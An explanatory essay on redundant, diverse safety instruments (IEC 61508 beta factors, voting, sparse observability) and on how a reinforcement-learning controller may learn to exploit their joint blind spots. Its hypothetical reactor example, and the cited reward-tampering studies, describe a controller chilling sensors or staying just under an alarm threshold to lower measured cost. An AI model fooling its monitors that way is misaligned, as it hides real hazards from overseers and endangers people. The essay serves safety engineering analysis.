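# Redundant and diverse safety instruments when a learning agent searches for their blind spots

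## What do redundancy, diversity and self-tests protect against?

A safety instrument is anything whose output people take as evidence that a system is safe, such as a temperature sensor on a reactor, a gas detector on an oil platform, a software test, or a program that scores another program's behaviour. Instruments fail, so engineers in the process industries, railways and nuclear power seldom rely on just one. They install more than they need (redundancy), choose ones that differ in operating principle, design or maker (diversity), have the equipment check itself automatically (self-tests), and test the whole arrangement periodically. Functional safety is the discipline that quantifies these practices, and its main international standard is IEC 61508.

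Functional safety was developed to deal with faults caused by wear, bad luck or human mistakes. Machine learning adds a different kind of problem. If a program learns by trial and error to run a plant, and its score depends partly on instrument readings, training can lead it to favour states in which the readings are wrong, because those states score well. How much of the older protection still works depends on what it was designed to stop and on the assumptions behind its calculations.

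### The safety function and its failures

The unit of analysis is the safety instrumented function, a chain of equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when some quantity leaves its allowed range. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, lists the links: sensors that detect the undesired event, a logic solver that interprets their signals and chooses an action, and final elements, such as valves or circuit breakers, that carry it out. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank in which an ordinary control system regulates the filling. If the system's control valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow, so a separate level sensor, logic solver and shutdown valve are installed to stop the flow. A demand is an occasion when this separate chain has to act. The chain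 does nothing between demands, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months.

*Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook used by the Norwegian petroleum industry, sorts failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from natural degradation while the device works within its design limits. Systematic failures can be traced to a particular cause, usually an error in specification, design, installation, operation or maintenance. For example, a technician might leave a sensor's isolation valve closed, so that the sensor no longer touches the fluid it should measure, or a programmer might set a high alarm at a level where it can never sound. The handbook assumes that random failures affect one component at a time. Systematic failures can affect many at once, since the same technician or programmer has often handled all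 of them.

Failures can also be divided by their effect. A safe failure may shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, which stops production and requires a risky restart. A dangerous failure leaves the device unable to act on a demand. The equipment's automatic self-tests detect some dangerous failures by picking up a lost signal, a signal outside its range, or a disagreement between redundant modules. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that these tests detect. If a sensor fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and its self-tests have a coverage of 90%, undetected dangerous failures remain at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. These undetected failures dominate most reliability calculations, because repair crews normally deal with detected faults within days. Coverage never reaches 100%, and the figure applies to the faults for which the designers wrote the tests.

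The remaining faults are left to the proof test, a full test that staff carry out by hand, typically once a year. Hauge and colleagues, in the 2010 handbook, give reasons to doubt analysts' usual assumption that this test finds every fault. A technician who tests a gas detector by feeding test gas through a special port will not notice if dirt has blocked the main ports. Testing a pressure transmitter by pressing directly on its diaphragm leaves the pipe that leads to it untested. A valve may close at every test and then stick in a real emergency because its actuator is too weak to close it against high process pressure. The handbook adds a separate probability for such faults, which stay hidden until a real demand reveals them.

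### Voting and the probability of failure on demand

When a plant has several instruments, a voting rule combines their readings into one decision. Under 1oo2 ("one out of two"), either of two instruments can trigger a shutdown, while 2oo3 requires a shutdown signal from two of three. A 1oo2 pair still protects the plant when one instrument fails dangerously, but a false alarm from either one stops production. A 2oo3 group still protects the plant when one instrument is stuck on "safe", and a single false alarm doesn't stop production, which makes it attractive where unplanned shutdowns are expensive.

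The usual measure of protection is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures in one channel (an instrument and its signal path), and let T be the time between proof tests. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, so its average is about λT/2. With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the average PFD is about 4.4×10⁻³.

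A 1oo2 pair fails only when both members have failed. If the members fail independently, the probability of this at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand work this case with the same numbers and get an average PFD of 2.56×10⁻⁵. The average PFD is also the share of time the function is unavailable, which is about 38 hours a year for the single channel and about 13 minutes a year for the pair. Adding the second sensor therefore appears to reduce downtime by a factor of 170.

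Most of that gain disappears once the two sensors can fail together. In a common-cause failure, several instruments fail from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split that cause into a root cause, which makes one item fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes the others to the same root cause. The coupling factor can be a shared design, software, maintenance staff or location. In their fault tree for two pressure sensors, the sensors can fail separately, or they can fail together because solids plug their shared pipe connection or someone miscalibrates both in the same way.

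The common way to put this into the sum is the beta factor, β, which dates from the nuclear industry of the mid-1970s. It is the fraction of a channel's failures that strike its redundant partners too. The failure rate splits into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The shared part behaves like one extra component that can defeat the whole group alone, so its contribution has the single-channel form:

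PFD (1oo2) ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β = 5%, the first term is about 2.3×10⁻⁵ and the second, shared term is about 2.2×10⁻⁴. The total, 2.4×10⁻⁴, is more than nine times the figure for an independent pair, and nine tenths of it comes from the shared term. Adding identical sensors cannot reduce the PFD in this model below the shared term, βλT/2, so redundancy can improve on one sensor by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 when β = 5%.

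For a 2oo3 group the independent part is three times larger, because any of three pairs of failures will defeat the vote:

PFD (2oo3) ≈ ((1−β)λT)² + βλT/2

Rausand and Lundteigen attribute the unchanged shared term to a simplification in the model, which treats every common-cause event as disabling all the channels. Events in the field often affect only some of them, such as two sensors out of three, and analysts can correct for this in several ways. IEC 61508 multiplies the 1oo2 beta by 1.5 for a 2oo3 group, according to *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025), an unreviewed preprint.

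Diversity enters this calculation through β. Two sensors that work on different physical principles should have fewer coupling factors between them, so the analyst may use a smaller β. But diversity can also lead to more maintenance mistakes. On a site with many kinds of device, technicians may go a long time without working on any given one, and they make more mistakes when they do. The formula takes β as an input, so whoever supplies it needs evidence of how far different kinds of instrument fail in different places.

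### Where beta values come from

Values of β come mostly from checklists. Humphreys published an early one in 1987, which scores eight aspects of design, operation and environment using weights that experts chose. It gives maintenance and operating procedures the heaviest weight and allows β to be as high as 30%. The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 questions under eight headings and gives β values between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds 33 questions to it. Typical questions on the combined list are whether redundant sensors are far enough apart, whether they use different physical principles, and whether different people maintain each channel at different times.

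Such lists are useful prompts for a designer but weak measurements. The standard does not explain how the scores were derived, and Rausand and Lundteigen observe that fixing one or two of the listed weaknesses often does not change β, because β moves only in steps.

Field data are scarce, especially outside the nuclear industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues provide the most informative data for ordinary process instruments in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). With the people who ran the equipment, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. They counted dangerous failures that no automatic test had detected, and looked for groups of similar components that had failed from the same cause and been discovered at the same time. Based on these data, they recommend beta values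 of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in the industry's data handbook.

Most of what they found was mundane. Nineteen shutdown valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. Eleven more could not close because someone had installed the type that springs open on loss of power instead of the type that springs shut. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed their test together, then did so again two years later, and no one investigated the cause further. In many cases, plant staff had recorded the faults separately and had not noticed that they were related.

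The higher figure depends heavily on how failures are counted, as the data for level transmitters show. Out of 346 devices, 54 had an undetected dangerous failure. Forty-one of these were single events, and the other thirteen fell into three common-cause events of nine, two and two devices. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24%, but this overstates the danger to any one safety function, since the nine transmitters that failed together did not necessarily belong to the same one. Counting each common-cause event as only two failures gives 13%. A third method estimates the probability that, when one device has failed, a second, specified device in its group has failed with it. This gives 18%, on a rough assumption about the size of the groups. Hauge and colleagues relied mainly on the third method and chose 15% for all process transmitters. Even the lowest of the three estimates is above the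 IEC checklist's maximum of 10%.

The estimates vary widely between plants, from 5% to 40% for shutdown valves. There is also almost no evidence for temperature instruments. The 369 temperature transmitters in the survey had three undetected dangerous failures in about 13 million operating hours, none of them shared, so the 15% for this group is taken from level and pressure transmitters.

Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, argues instead that the IEC checklist often overestimates beta, leading designers to add needless complexity and cost. Her setting is railway signalling, and the two claims could both be right in their own industries. For process sensors, though, the Norwegian counts are direct evidence of the opposite. More importantly here, she and the Norwegian team agree that operation and maintenance contribute heavily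 to shared failures. In her railway data these are the main contributors, while the standard emphasizes design.

The table applies the two formulas with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, first for independent channels, then with a beta of the traditional size, and then with the field value of beta. This λ is realistic, since dividing failures by operating hours in the Norwegian data gives about 1.4×10⁻⁶ per hour for pressure transmitters and about 2×10⁻⁷ for temperature transmitters.

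| Arrangement | β | Average PFD | Time out of action per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | – | 4.4×10⁻³ | 38 hours |
| 1oo2 | 0 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 13 minutes |
| 1oo2 | 5% | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 2.1 hours |
| 1oo2 | 15% | 6.8×10⁻⁴ | 5.9 hours |
| 2oo3 | 0 | 7.7×10⁻⁵ | 40 minutes |
| 2oo3 | 5% | 2.9×10⁻⁴ | 2.5 hours |
| 2oo3 | 15% | 7.1×10⁻⁴ | 6.2 hours |

At a beta of 15%, the second sensor gives a six- or sevenfold improvement, far less than 170-fold. It is still well worth having, and the choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3 hardly affects the result.

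### The assumption beneath the sum

All of these figures assume a constant failure rate, λ. Under the conditions Lundteigen and Rausand set out, the time to an undetected dangerous failure follows an exponential distribution, so a working sensor is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any other. They give the PFD as the preferred measure when demands come less than once a year and the safety function operates independently of the plant's control system. The beta factor removes only the assumption that channels fail separately. Shared failures still have a constant rate, βλ, and analysts often model the shocks behind them as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random with a fixed average frequency. In all of these models, how often faults occur does not depend on what the controller gains from them.

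In a risk calculation, the analyst multiplies the frequency of demands by the PFD to get the frequency of accidents. For the 1oo2 pair with β = 5% and one demand every ten years, this gives one accident in roughly 41,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if demands arrive independently of the sensors' condition. If every demand arrived while both sensors were wrong, accidents would be as frequent as demands, one every ten years, regardless of λ and β.

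Systematic failures already fit the assumption imperfectly. The valve with the weak actuator sticks whenever process pressure is high enough. Its "failure probability" is the share of demands that occur at high pressure, so an estimate from past records holds as long as that share stays about the same. Engineers could accept this because nothing in a conventional control system selects for the conditions in which a safety device is weak.

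### A learned controller with a safety cost

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step it receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action and collects a number called the reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward over a run. Since reward alone can make a dangerous action worthwhile, designers may add a second number, the safety cost, and require that its expected total over a run stay below a limit. One way to enforce the limit is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The training algorithm raises the weight when runs exceed the limit and lowers it when they stay under. In a plant, designers compute the cost from instrument readings, so training lowers the measured cost and reduces the true hazard, the dangerous condition itself, only as far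 as the readings follow it.

In a constructed example, a learned controller runs a heated reactor and earns reward for output, which rises with temperature. The hazard is an actual temperature above 200 °C. Three sensors measure the temperature: two thermocouples, which are metal junctions whose voltage depends on their temperature, and one infrared sensor, which measures heat radiation from the surface. All three can measure only up to 250 °C. At each step, the system takes the middle of the three readings as the measured temperature, and the controller receives a penalty of one for every measured degree above 200.

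Taking the middle reading is a form of 2oo3 voting, since the middle of three numbers exceeds 200 exactly when at least two of them do. If one sensor fails, the result stays within the range of the two good readings, whatever the faulty one reads. Suppose the reactor is at 230 °C and the sensors read 228, 231 and 226. The measured temperature is 228 and the cost for that step is 28. If the first thermocouple then breaks and reads 20, the measured temperature becomes 226 and the cost falls to 26.

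If both thermocouples work loose from the vessel and read 190 and 191, the middle reading is 191 and the cost falls to zero with the reactor still at 230. An instrument's blind spot is the set of states in which it reads safe although the hazard is present. The joint blind spot is the set of states in which enough instruments are wrong together for the whole set to report safety, and here two sensors are enough. The formulas treat this event as rare. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 15%, the trio would be out of action for about six hours a year on average, but a single β for the group does not reflect that the two thermocouples have far more in common with each other than either has with the infrared sensor.

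The formulas do not cover the end of the sensors' range. At 250 °C all three sensors read 250 and the controller receives a penalty of 50 per step. They still read 250 at 300 °C and at 400 °C, so each degree above 250 adds output without increasing the penalty. All three sensors are in working order, so there is no failure to include in λ.

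## How can training find a fault that chance would almost never produce?

Training can lower the reactor controller's measured cost by teaching it to cool the reactor or to bring the readings down in some other way. Which of these happens depends on how the algorithm uses reward and cost to update the policy.

### The constrained objective

Let R be the total reward that a policy collects in an average run, C the total measured cost, and d the limit on that cost. Many methods combine the three in one score, known as a Lagrangian:

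score = R − λ(C − d)

Here λ is the penalty weight, which the algorithm adjusts during training, not the failure rate that reliability engineers also call λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as often the most practical way to train a policy under a constraint. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies it to robot controllers that train inside a learned model of the world, where the cost is also an estimate.

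To improve the policy, the algorithm tries an action and estimates how much more reward the run will bring than the policy's average from that state (A_R), and how much more cost (A_C). It then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇score = average of [∇log π(a|s) × (A_R − λA_C)]

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ marks the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. An action becomes more likely when A_R − λA_C is positive and less likely when it is negative. The limit d is a constant, so it drops out. The true hazard does not appear in the formula at all.

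Suppose each degree of temperature adds one point of reward and λ is 2. The reactor is again at 230 °C, the thermocouples read 228 and 231, and the infrared sensor reads 226. If the agent cools the reactor by 10 degrees, the middle reading falls from 228 to 218 and the score changes by −10 + 2×10 = +10. If it instead sends cold feed past the two thermocouples, their readings fall by 13 degrees but the reactor stays as hot as before. The readings are then 215, 218 and 226, so the middle one is again 218, and the score rises by 20 because no output is lost.

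Training makes both actions more likely, but favours the cold feed. A larger λ does not change that order, because it adds the same amount to both. If λ is reduced to 0.5, cooling the reactor loses 5 points while chilling the sensors still gains 5. For training to reinforce an action, it is enough that the action occurred during training and that the measured cost fell afterwards. The agent does not need to intend to deceive or have any representation of what a thermocouple is.

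Adjusting λ can then make matters worse by turning the error in the readings into extra heat in the reactor. Once the cold feed brings the measured cost below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ, which reduces the penalty for each measured degree. The policy can then raise the temperature until the measured cost reaches the limit again.

A simulated cleaning robot is a simpler example of the same choice. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), the robot can raise its measured score by covering dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. The proposed remedy adds a constraint on exactly those two behaviours. This helps with shortcuts that designers have already noticed and can measure, but the constraint relies on one more reading, which may have blind spots of its own. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating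 Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses misleading rewards and explicitly assumes that any safety constraints are well specified, whereas in the reactor the reward is accurate and the constraint is at fault.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose random behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a joint blind spot on each try. The probability of entering it at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N, which is 63% for a million tries and 99.995% for ten million. A plant that makes one decision a minute needs almost two years for a million tries, whereas a fast simulator may need only hours.

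Under chance alone, these visits would hardly matter, because ten million one-minute decisions would include only about ten bad minutes in nineteen years. In training, a visit that scores well makes the next visit more likely, so a state that began as a one-in-a-million accident can become part of normal operation. But the 63% is only the probability of a first visit. One good result can get lost among thousands of others, so learning the behaviour may take several visits, or an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly.

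Training can find the blind spots of two instruments one at a time if misleading just one lowers the training loss a little. It can keep the behaviour that misleads the first instrument and then look for a way to mislead the second. Random behaviour has to enter both blind spots at once, which happens only once in 10¹² tries if they are independent and each has a probability of one in a million. Safety engineers would therefore expect a second instrument to make the search far harder, but this assumes that misleading only one brings no benefit.

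| Tries | One blind spot | Two, each with its own gain | Two, with a gain only when both occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 26% | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.95% | 0.001% |

The middle column assumes that the search finds the blind spots one at a time and keeps the first while looking for the second. Real training will be messier, but the table shows how much depends on rewards for partial progress. The reactor's middle reading gives a small reward of this kind, because it drops from 228 to 226 if either thermocouple alone goes cold. A plain 2oo3 vote on whether to shut down would give no reward until two sensors were wrong.

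A policy may also have to lose reward before it reaches a blind spot. Suppose none of the three sensors reads above 250 °C. With λ at 2, a policy that starts at 200 °C loses one point net for every degree up to 250 and recovers the loss only at 300, so small policy changes will lead back to 200. If λ is 0.5 early in training, each degree brings a net gain, and the policy can move past 250. Raising λ afterwards may not bring it back, because cooling from 300 to 295 lowers output without reducing the measured penalty. The sensors would still read 250, so an operator could see that the reactor was too hot.

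Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this kind of search on simulated robots with artificial sensor faults. A four-legged robot received a false bonus when its forward speed and its contact force with the ground were both high, as if a motion sensor had exceeded its range. A running robot received one when its front tip was low and its speed was high, to simulate an optical sensor failure. Random movements were so unlikely to trigger these faults that the researchers could use data from those movements as fault-free. The standard learning algorithm still learned to favour the bonus over the intended movement.

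Rewards for partial progress probably explain much of this result. Both robots earn reward for moving forward, so as they improve, they approach the speeds at which the fault occurs. The experiment is good evidence that training reaches states that random behaviour misses. It is weaker evidence about how often real sensor faults would increase an agent's reward, since the researchers attached the bonus to the fault themselves.

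### How strongly a reading steers the search

Search pressure is the degree to which training or selection favours behaviour that lowers a given reading. The same sensor can be under heavy pressure in one project and none in another, depending on how people use its output.

Training puts the most direct pressure on an instrument when its reading is part of the objective, as in the reactor. Every step then gives training a number to use, and even a tiny fall in the reading can influence the policy.

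An interlock may also stop the reactor whenever the measured temperature passes a threshold, and the controller then loses the reward for all the remaining steps. With 100 steps left at 80 points each, it loses 8,000 points, compared with a penalty of 56 for one step at a measured 228 °C when λ is 2. This gives it a large incentive to avoid the shutdown even though the objective has no penalty term. But the interlock either lets the reactor run or stops it, so a policy that makes one sensor read slightly wrong gains nothing by doing so.

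The pressure is weaker when people use a reading only to choose among finished runs. Suppose engineers train 100 policies. Ten are safe, 88 are dangerous and detected by the instrument, and two are dangerous but in its blind spot. Checking them with the instrument leaves twelve policies, the ten safe ones and the two in the blind spot. The dangerous share falls from 90% to 17%, but the share in the blind spot rises from 2% to 17%. Selection did not create those two policies; training had already produced them. However, if the engineers change the settings and train again after every disappointing check, the repeated rounds become a slow search.

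Training does not push an agent to fool an instrument whose reading nobody acts on. That instrument can still be wrong when it is most needed if it has the same weakness as an instrument in the objective. For example, a spare thermocouple next to the other two would go cold along with them, even if nobody used its reading.

### Faults that training cannot use

A policy can cause only faults that its actions can affect. If a technician leaves a pressure sensor's isolation valve closed, the controller's heater settings did not cause that fault. The controller may still learn to exploit the closed valve if this happens during training and shows in its observations, for example as a pressure signal that stays flat while the heater is on. It could then learn to run hot whenever the signal is flat. Dangerous operation would coincide with the sensor fault even though the fault occurred by chance.

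While it trains in a simulator, a policy also cannot learn to use a sensor fault that the simulator lacks. Opryshko and colleagues relied on this in their gridworlds, small worlds of square cells. In one, an agent waters tomatoes, and stepping onto a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. Their safe version has no bucket. The standard learner trained first in the safe version, then continued learning in the full one, where it learned to use the bucket. A simulator without the fault therefore protects against it only while all learning happens there. Engineers also cannot use such a simulator to find out which real faults a policy would have found.

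Even when an agent can reach a fault, training reinforces exploiting it only if doing so increases the agent's reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a test in which agents could press a button that tampered with their own reward signal instead of solving a small puzzle. With no penalty for pressing the button, only one of 20 training runs solved the puzzle. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised this to three, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 raised it to all 20. At a penalty of 0.1, seven runs still pressed the button at least once per episode, but they also solved the puzzle. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop with a different reward, where a penalty-free reset action cut the number of successful runs from 20 to four.

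These are toy problems in which the tampering action is labelled, so it is easy to penalize. To penalize the reactor controller for chilling its thermocouples, someone would need to have thought of that possibility, and another instrument would have to detect it. The results do suggest that small practical drawbacks matter. If cold feed were expensive enough, the controller would not learn to chill the thermocouples, however large the gap in the sensors.

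### Deliberate attackers

Reliability engineers have dealt before with adversaries who search for weaknesses, such as burglars, saboteurs and terrorists. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, criticize a common formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. It resembles the multiplication of demand frequency by the probability of failure on demand, and it has the same weakness. If attackers prefer vulnerable targets, the factors are correlated and the product can be far too low. The formula can also overstate the benefit of an improvement when the analyst holds the threat fixed. Bier et al. suggest that if every American post office had installed equipment to sterilize anthrax, attackers might have used a private courier instead. An analyst would make the same mistake by repairing one sensor and assuming that a learned controller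 will otherwise behave as before.

Game theory replaces the fixed threat with an opponent who chooses a best response. In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007), each side decides how much to spend on every component, and the component's probability of survival depends on both amounts. A series system needs all its components to work, so the attacker can concentrate on whichever costs least to defeat. A parallel system needs only one, so the attacker must defeat them all. When both sides value a two-component series system equally, the attacker ends up with 7/27 of that value and the defender with 4/27, even if attacking costs twice as much per unit of effort as defending. In a parallel system, the defender has the same advantage even if defending costs twice as much as attacking.

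Adding components helps the defender when they are in parallel and the attacker when they are in series. A 1oo2 pair of sensors is parallel, because a policy must mislead both to prevent a shutdown. Sensors that guard against different hazards form a series, because a mistake in any one leaves a hazard uncovered. In the same 2009 volume, Guikema reviews earlier work by Bier and colleagues and reports that the best way to defend a series system against a single, fully informed attack is to try to make all components equally hard to defeat. These results assume that components are independent. Hausken advises treating parts that depend strongly on each other as one component.

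When a system mixes both arrangements, an efficient attacker puts all its effort into one minimum cut-set, a smallest set of components whose joint failure defeats the system. *Defense-Attack Interaction over Optimally Designed Defense Systems via Games and Reliability* builds its model on this principle. In a 2oo3 group, any two sensors form such a set, so the level of protection depends on the pair that is easiest to mislead together. In the reactor, that pair is the two thermocouples.

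The best voting rule for chance failures isn't necessarily the best one under attack. In *Improving System Reliability against Rational Attacks under Given Resources*, Wang, Ren and colleagues consider nine components that each work with probability 0.90. If failures are independent, a majority vote among all nine gives the right answer with probability 0.9991. If an attacker controls five of them, the vote always fails, while consulting one component at random still succeeds 40% of the time. Random choice is much worse than the vote when fewer than half are compromised, so this result doesn't make a single random sensor a good design.

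Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure protection by the effort needed to defeat it. Their example is a motor controller that receives three encrypted copies of a sensor reading and takes a 2oo3 vote. To forge the result, an attacker must find the keys to two of the copies by trial and error. The number of attempts takes the place of operating time in an ordinary reliability calculation. If τ is the number of attempts divided by the number of possible keys, the attacker's probability of success is τ when all channels share a key and about τ²/2, for small τ, when they have different keys.

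The attacker needs about ten times as much effort with two keys as with one to reach a 2% chance of success, about three times as much for a 20% chance, and only twice as much for certainty. The second key therefore helps least against an attacker who can search almost everything, because the attacker can recognize the first correct key, keep it, and move on to the second. Partial gains in training have the same effect, so the table's probabilities for one and two blind spots are nearly equal at ten million tries.

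Gashi and colleagues also show that adding a channel can increase exposure. Suppose each make of encryption equipment has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw known to the attacker, and many makes are on the market. Using three makes instead of one reduces the probability of losing the vote from 10% to 2.8%. But anyone who breaks a single channel can read the sensor data, and the probability of that rises from 10% to 27%. Using two makes across three channels also raises the risk of a leak compared with using one, but the risk of losing the vote stays at 10%, because a flaw in the make that serves two channels is enough to lose it.

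The reactor has this last arrangement, with two of the three votes coming from one type of sensor. Exposure grows in the same way wherever the controller can gain from a single wrong reading. If the penalty depended on the lowest of the three temperatures, a fourth sensor would give the controller another chance to benefit from a reading that is too low, but under a rule that acts on the highest temperature, the fourth sensor would have to read too low along with the others.

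Some security specialists object to this approach, arguing that probabilities do not apply to deliberate attacks. Gashi and colleagues answer that probability is a way to reason consistently under uncertainty and does not require the opponent to be random. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives a fuller reply by distinguishing the mechanism of a failure from the process the owner observes. A software bug is deterministic, since the same input always triggers it, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. Similarly, an attacker acts on purpose but has incomplete knowledge of the system, and the owner does not know when an attack will succeed.

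The reply is convincing for the first success. But Littlewood and Strigini themselves point out that the process changes once intruders have found a hole, because they may use it intensively until someone closes it. That change is the central difficulty with a learned controller. Engineers can assign a probability that the controller will discover a blind spot during training, but after discovery the old failure rate no longer describes how often the controller will be in that blind spot.

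A trained policy differs from a human attacker in ways that both help and hurt the defender. Hausken's attacker profits when the system fails. The reactor controller gains nothing from an accident itself, and training will favour honest operation if it scores better. A human can also study manuals, bribe a technician or invent a new kind of attack, while the controller can only operate its valves and heaters. An agent built on a large language model may be closer to the human case, since it can bring knowledge of instruments. But the controller can easily make millions of attempts without fear of arrest, and one may work without anyone noticing. Engineers can, however, rerun its training from different random starts and count how often it finds the fault, as *Satisfied, Not Solving* did with 20 runs at each price.

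## How many instruments must stay honest, and what does disagreement reveal?

Failure rates are of little use for judging a sensor once training can cause it to fail. But we can still ask how many sensors can be wrong at once before the whole set becomes useless, whatever the wrong ones read. Control theory answers this exactly without failure rates, using only an upper limit, k, on the number of wrong sensors.

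### Sensors that measure one quantity

Suppose several sensors measure the same temperature. Up to k of them are corrupted and can read anything, and nobody knows which ones. The rest read exactly the true value.

If at most k sensors can be corrupted, detecting corruption takes k+1 sensors. At least one of them is then correct, so any false reading will differ from it, and if all the readings agree, they are all true. With only k sensors, all of them could be corrupted to show the same false value, and the readings would look normal.

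If up to k sensors can be corrupted, recovering the true temperature takes 2k+1 sensors. At least k+1 of them will show the true value and at most k can show a false one, so any value that k+1 sensors share must be true. With only 2k sensors, half might read 190 and half 230, and either half could be the corrupted one.

The reactor's three sensors can therefore reveal two corrupted ones but correct only one. When both thermocouples work loose and read 190 and 191 while the infrared sensor reads 226, anyone who sees all three numbers can tell that something is wrong, but the middle reading, 191, doesn't show it. A safety system that shuts down whenever the sensors disagree needs fewer correct sensors than one that must work out the true value and keep running. But it will stop the plant for a single harmless fault, which 2oo3 voting was meant to avoid.

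### Sensors that measure different things

In most plants, no single sensor measures everything that matters. Engineers describe the plant by its state, a list of numbers such as temperatures, levels and flows, and they know roughly how the state changes over time. The plant is observable if they can determine its state from that knowledge and the sensor readings over some period.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any s sensors. They prove that, without noise, the state can be recovered despite k corrupted sensors exactly when the system is 2k-sparse observable.

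To see why, suppose two different states both fit the same readings, each with a different set of at most k corrupted sensors. Together, the two sets contain at most 2k sensors. All the other sensors are correct under both explanations, so their readings fit both states. But if the system is 2k-sparse observable, those readings determine the state, so the two states must be the same. Conversely, if two different states give the same readings on all but some 2k sensors, an attacker can make half of those 2k sensors match one state and the other half match the other.

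The limit at half the sensors follows from the theorem. If half are corrupted, 2k equals the total number of sensors, so the plant would have to be observable with no sensors left. More computing power or a better model of the plant cannot change this limit.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, derive the same limits from the theory of error-correcting codes. They treat each sensor's readings as one symbol of a message. Let θ be the largest number such that any θ sensors can be removed and the rest still determine the state. The messages for two different states then differ in at least θ+1 symbols. The system can detect corruption of up to θ sensors, and can correct corruption of k sensors when 2k is no larger than θ. If p sensors all measure the same quantity, any one of them is enough, so θ = p−1 and the earlier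 rules follow.

One example of a failure has five sensors, two of them corrupted, and θ = 3. Sensor 1 reads the same in states A and B. Sensors 2 and 3 show the values for A, and sensors 4 and 5 show the values for B. Either the plant is in A and sensors 4 and 5 are corrupted, or it is in B and sensors 2 and 3 are.

The number of sensors alone can therefore be misleading. A cart on a track might have three position sensors and two speedometers. Position readings at two moments give the cart's speed, but speed readings can't show where it started. Removing the three position sensors makes the position unknowable, so θ is 2, and the five sensors give no more protection than the three position sensors would alone.

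| Arrangement | Corrupted sensors it always reveals | Corrupted sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors of one quantity | 1 | 0 |
| Three sensors of one quantity | 2 | 1 |
| Five sensors of one quantity | 4 | 2 |
| Cart with three position sensors and two speedometers | 2 | 1 |

These results also assume that the estimator knows what the controller did to the plant. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, drop that assumption for up to r actuators, such as valves and heaters. Recovery then requires that the state can be determined after removing any 2k sensors and without knowing what any 2r actuators did. A log of a learned controller's commands helps only as long as the valves carry them out.

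### What noise changes

Real sensors never agree exactly, so a small difference between two readings no longer proves that either is corrupted. In *On Redundant Observability*, Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) work out how much corruption can go undetected when ordinary errors never exceed a known size v. For p sensors measuring the same temperature, their test raises an alarm if any reading differs from the average by more than √p × v. If there is no alarm and at least one sensor is accurate to within v, the average is wrong by at most (1+√p) × v, because it is within √p × v of that sensor's reading, which is within v of the true temperature.

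In the reactor, the infrared sensor read 226 when the temperature was 230, so v must be at least 4 degrees. With three sensors and v at 4, the alarm threshold is 6.9 degrees, and the average can be wrong by up to 10.9 degrees without an alarm. When the controller sent cold feed past the thermocouples, the readings were 215, 218 and 226. No reading is more than 6.3 degrees from their average of 219.7, so the alarm does not go off, even though the average is more than 10 degrees too low. The loose thermocouples would set it off, because the average of 190, 191 and 226 is 202.3 and the infrared reading is almost 24 degrees above it.

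With noisy instruments, the protection therefore covers only large corruption. That may be enough against a broken sensor, which can read anything. It is less reassuring against a policy that loses reward whenever the alarm sounds, because training will tend to favour chilling the thermocouples by slightly less than would trigger the alarm.

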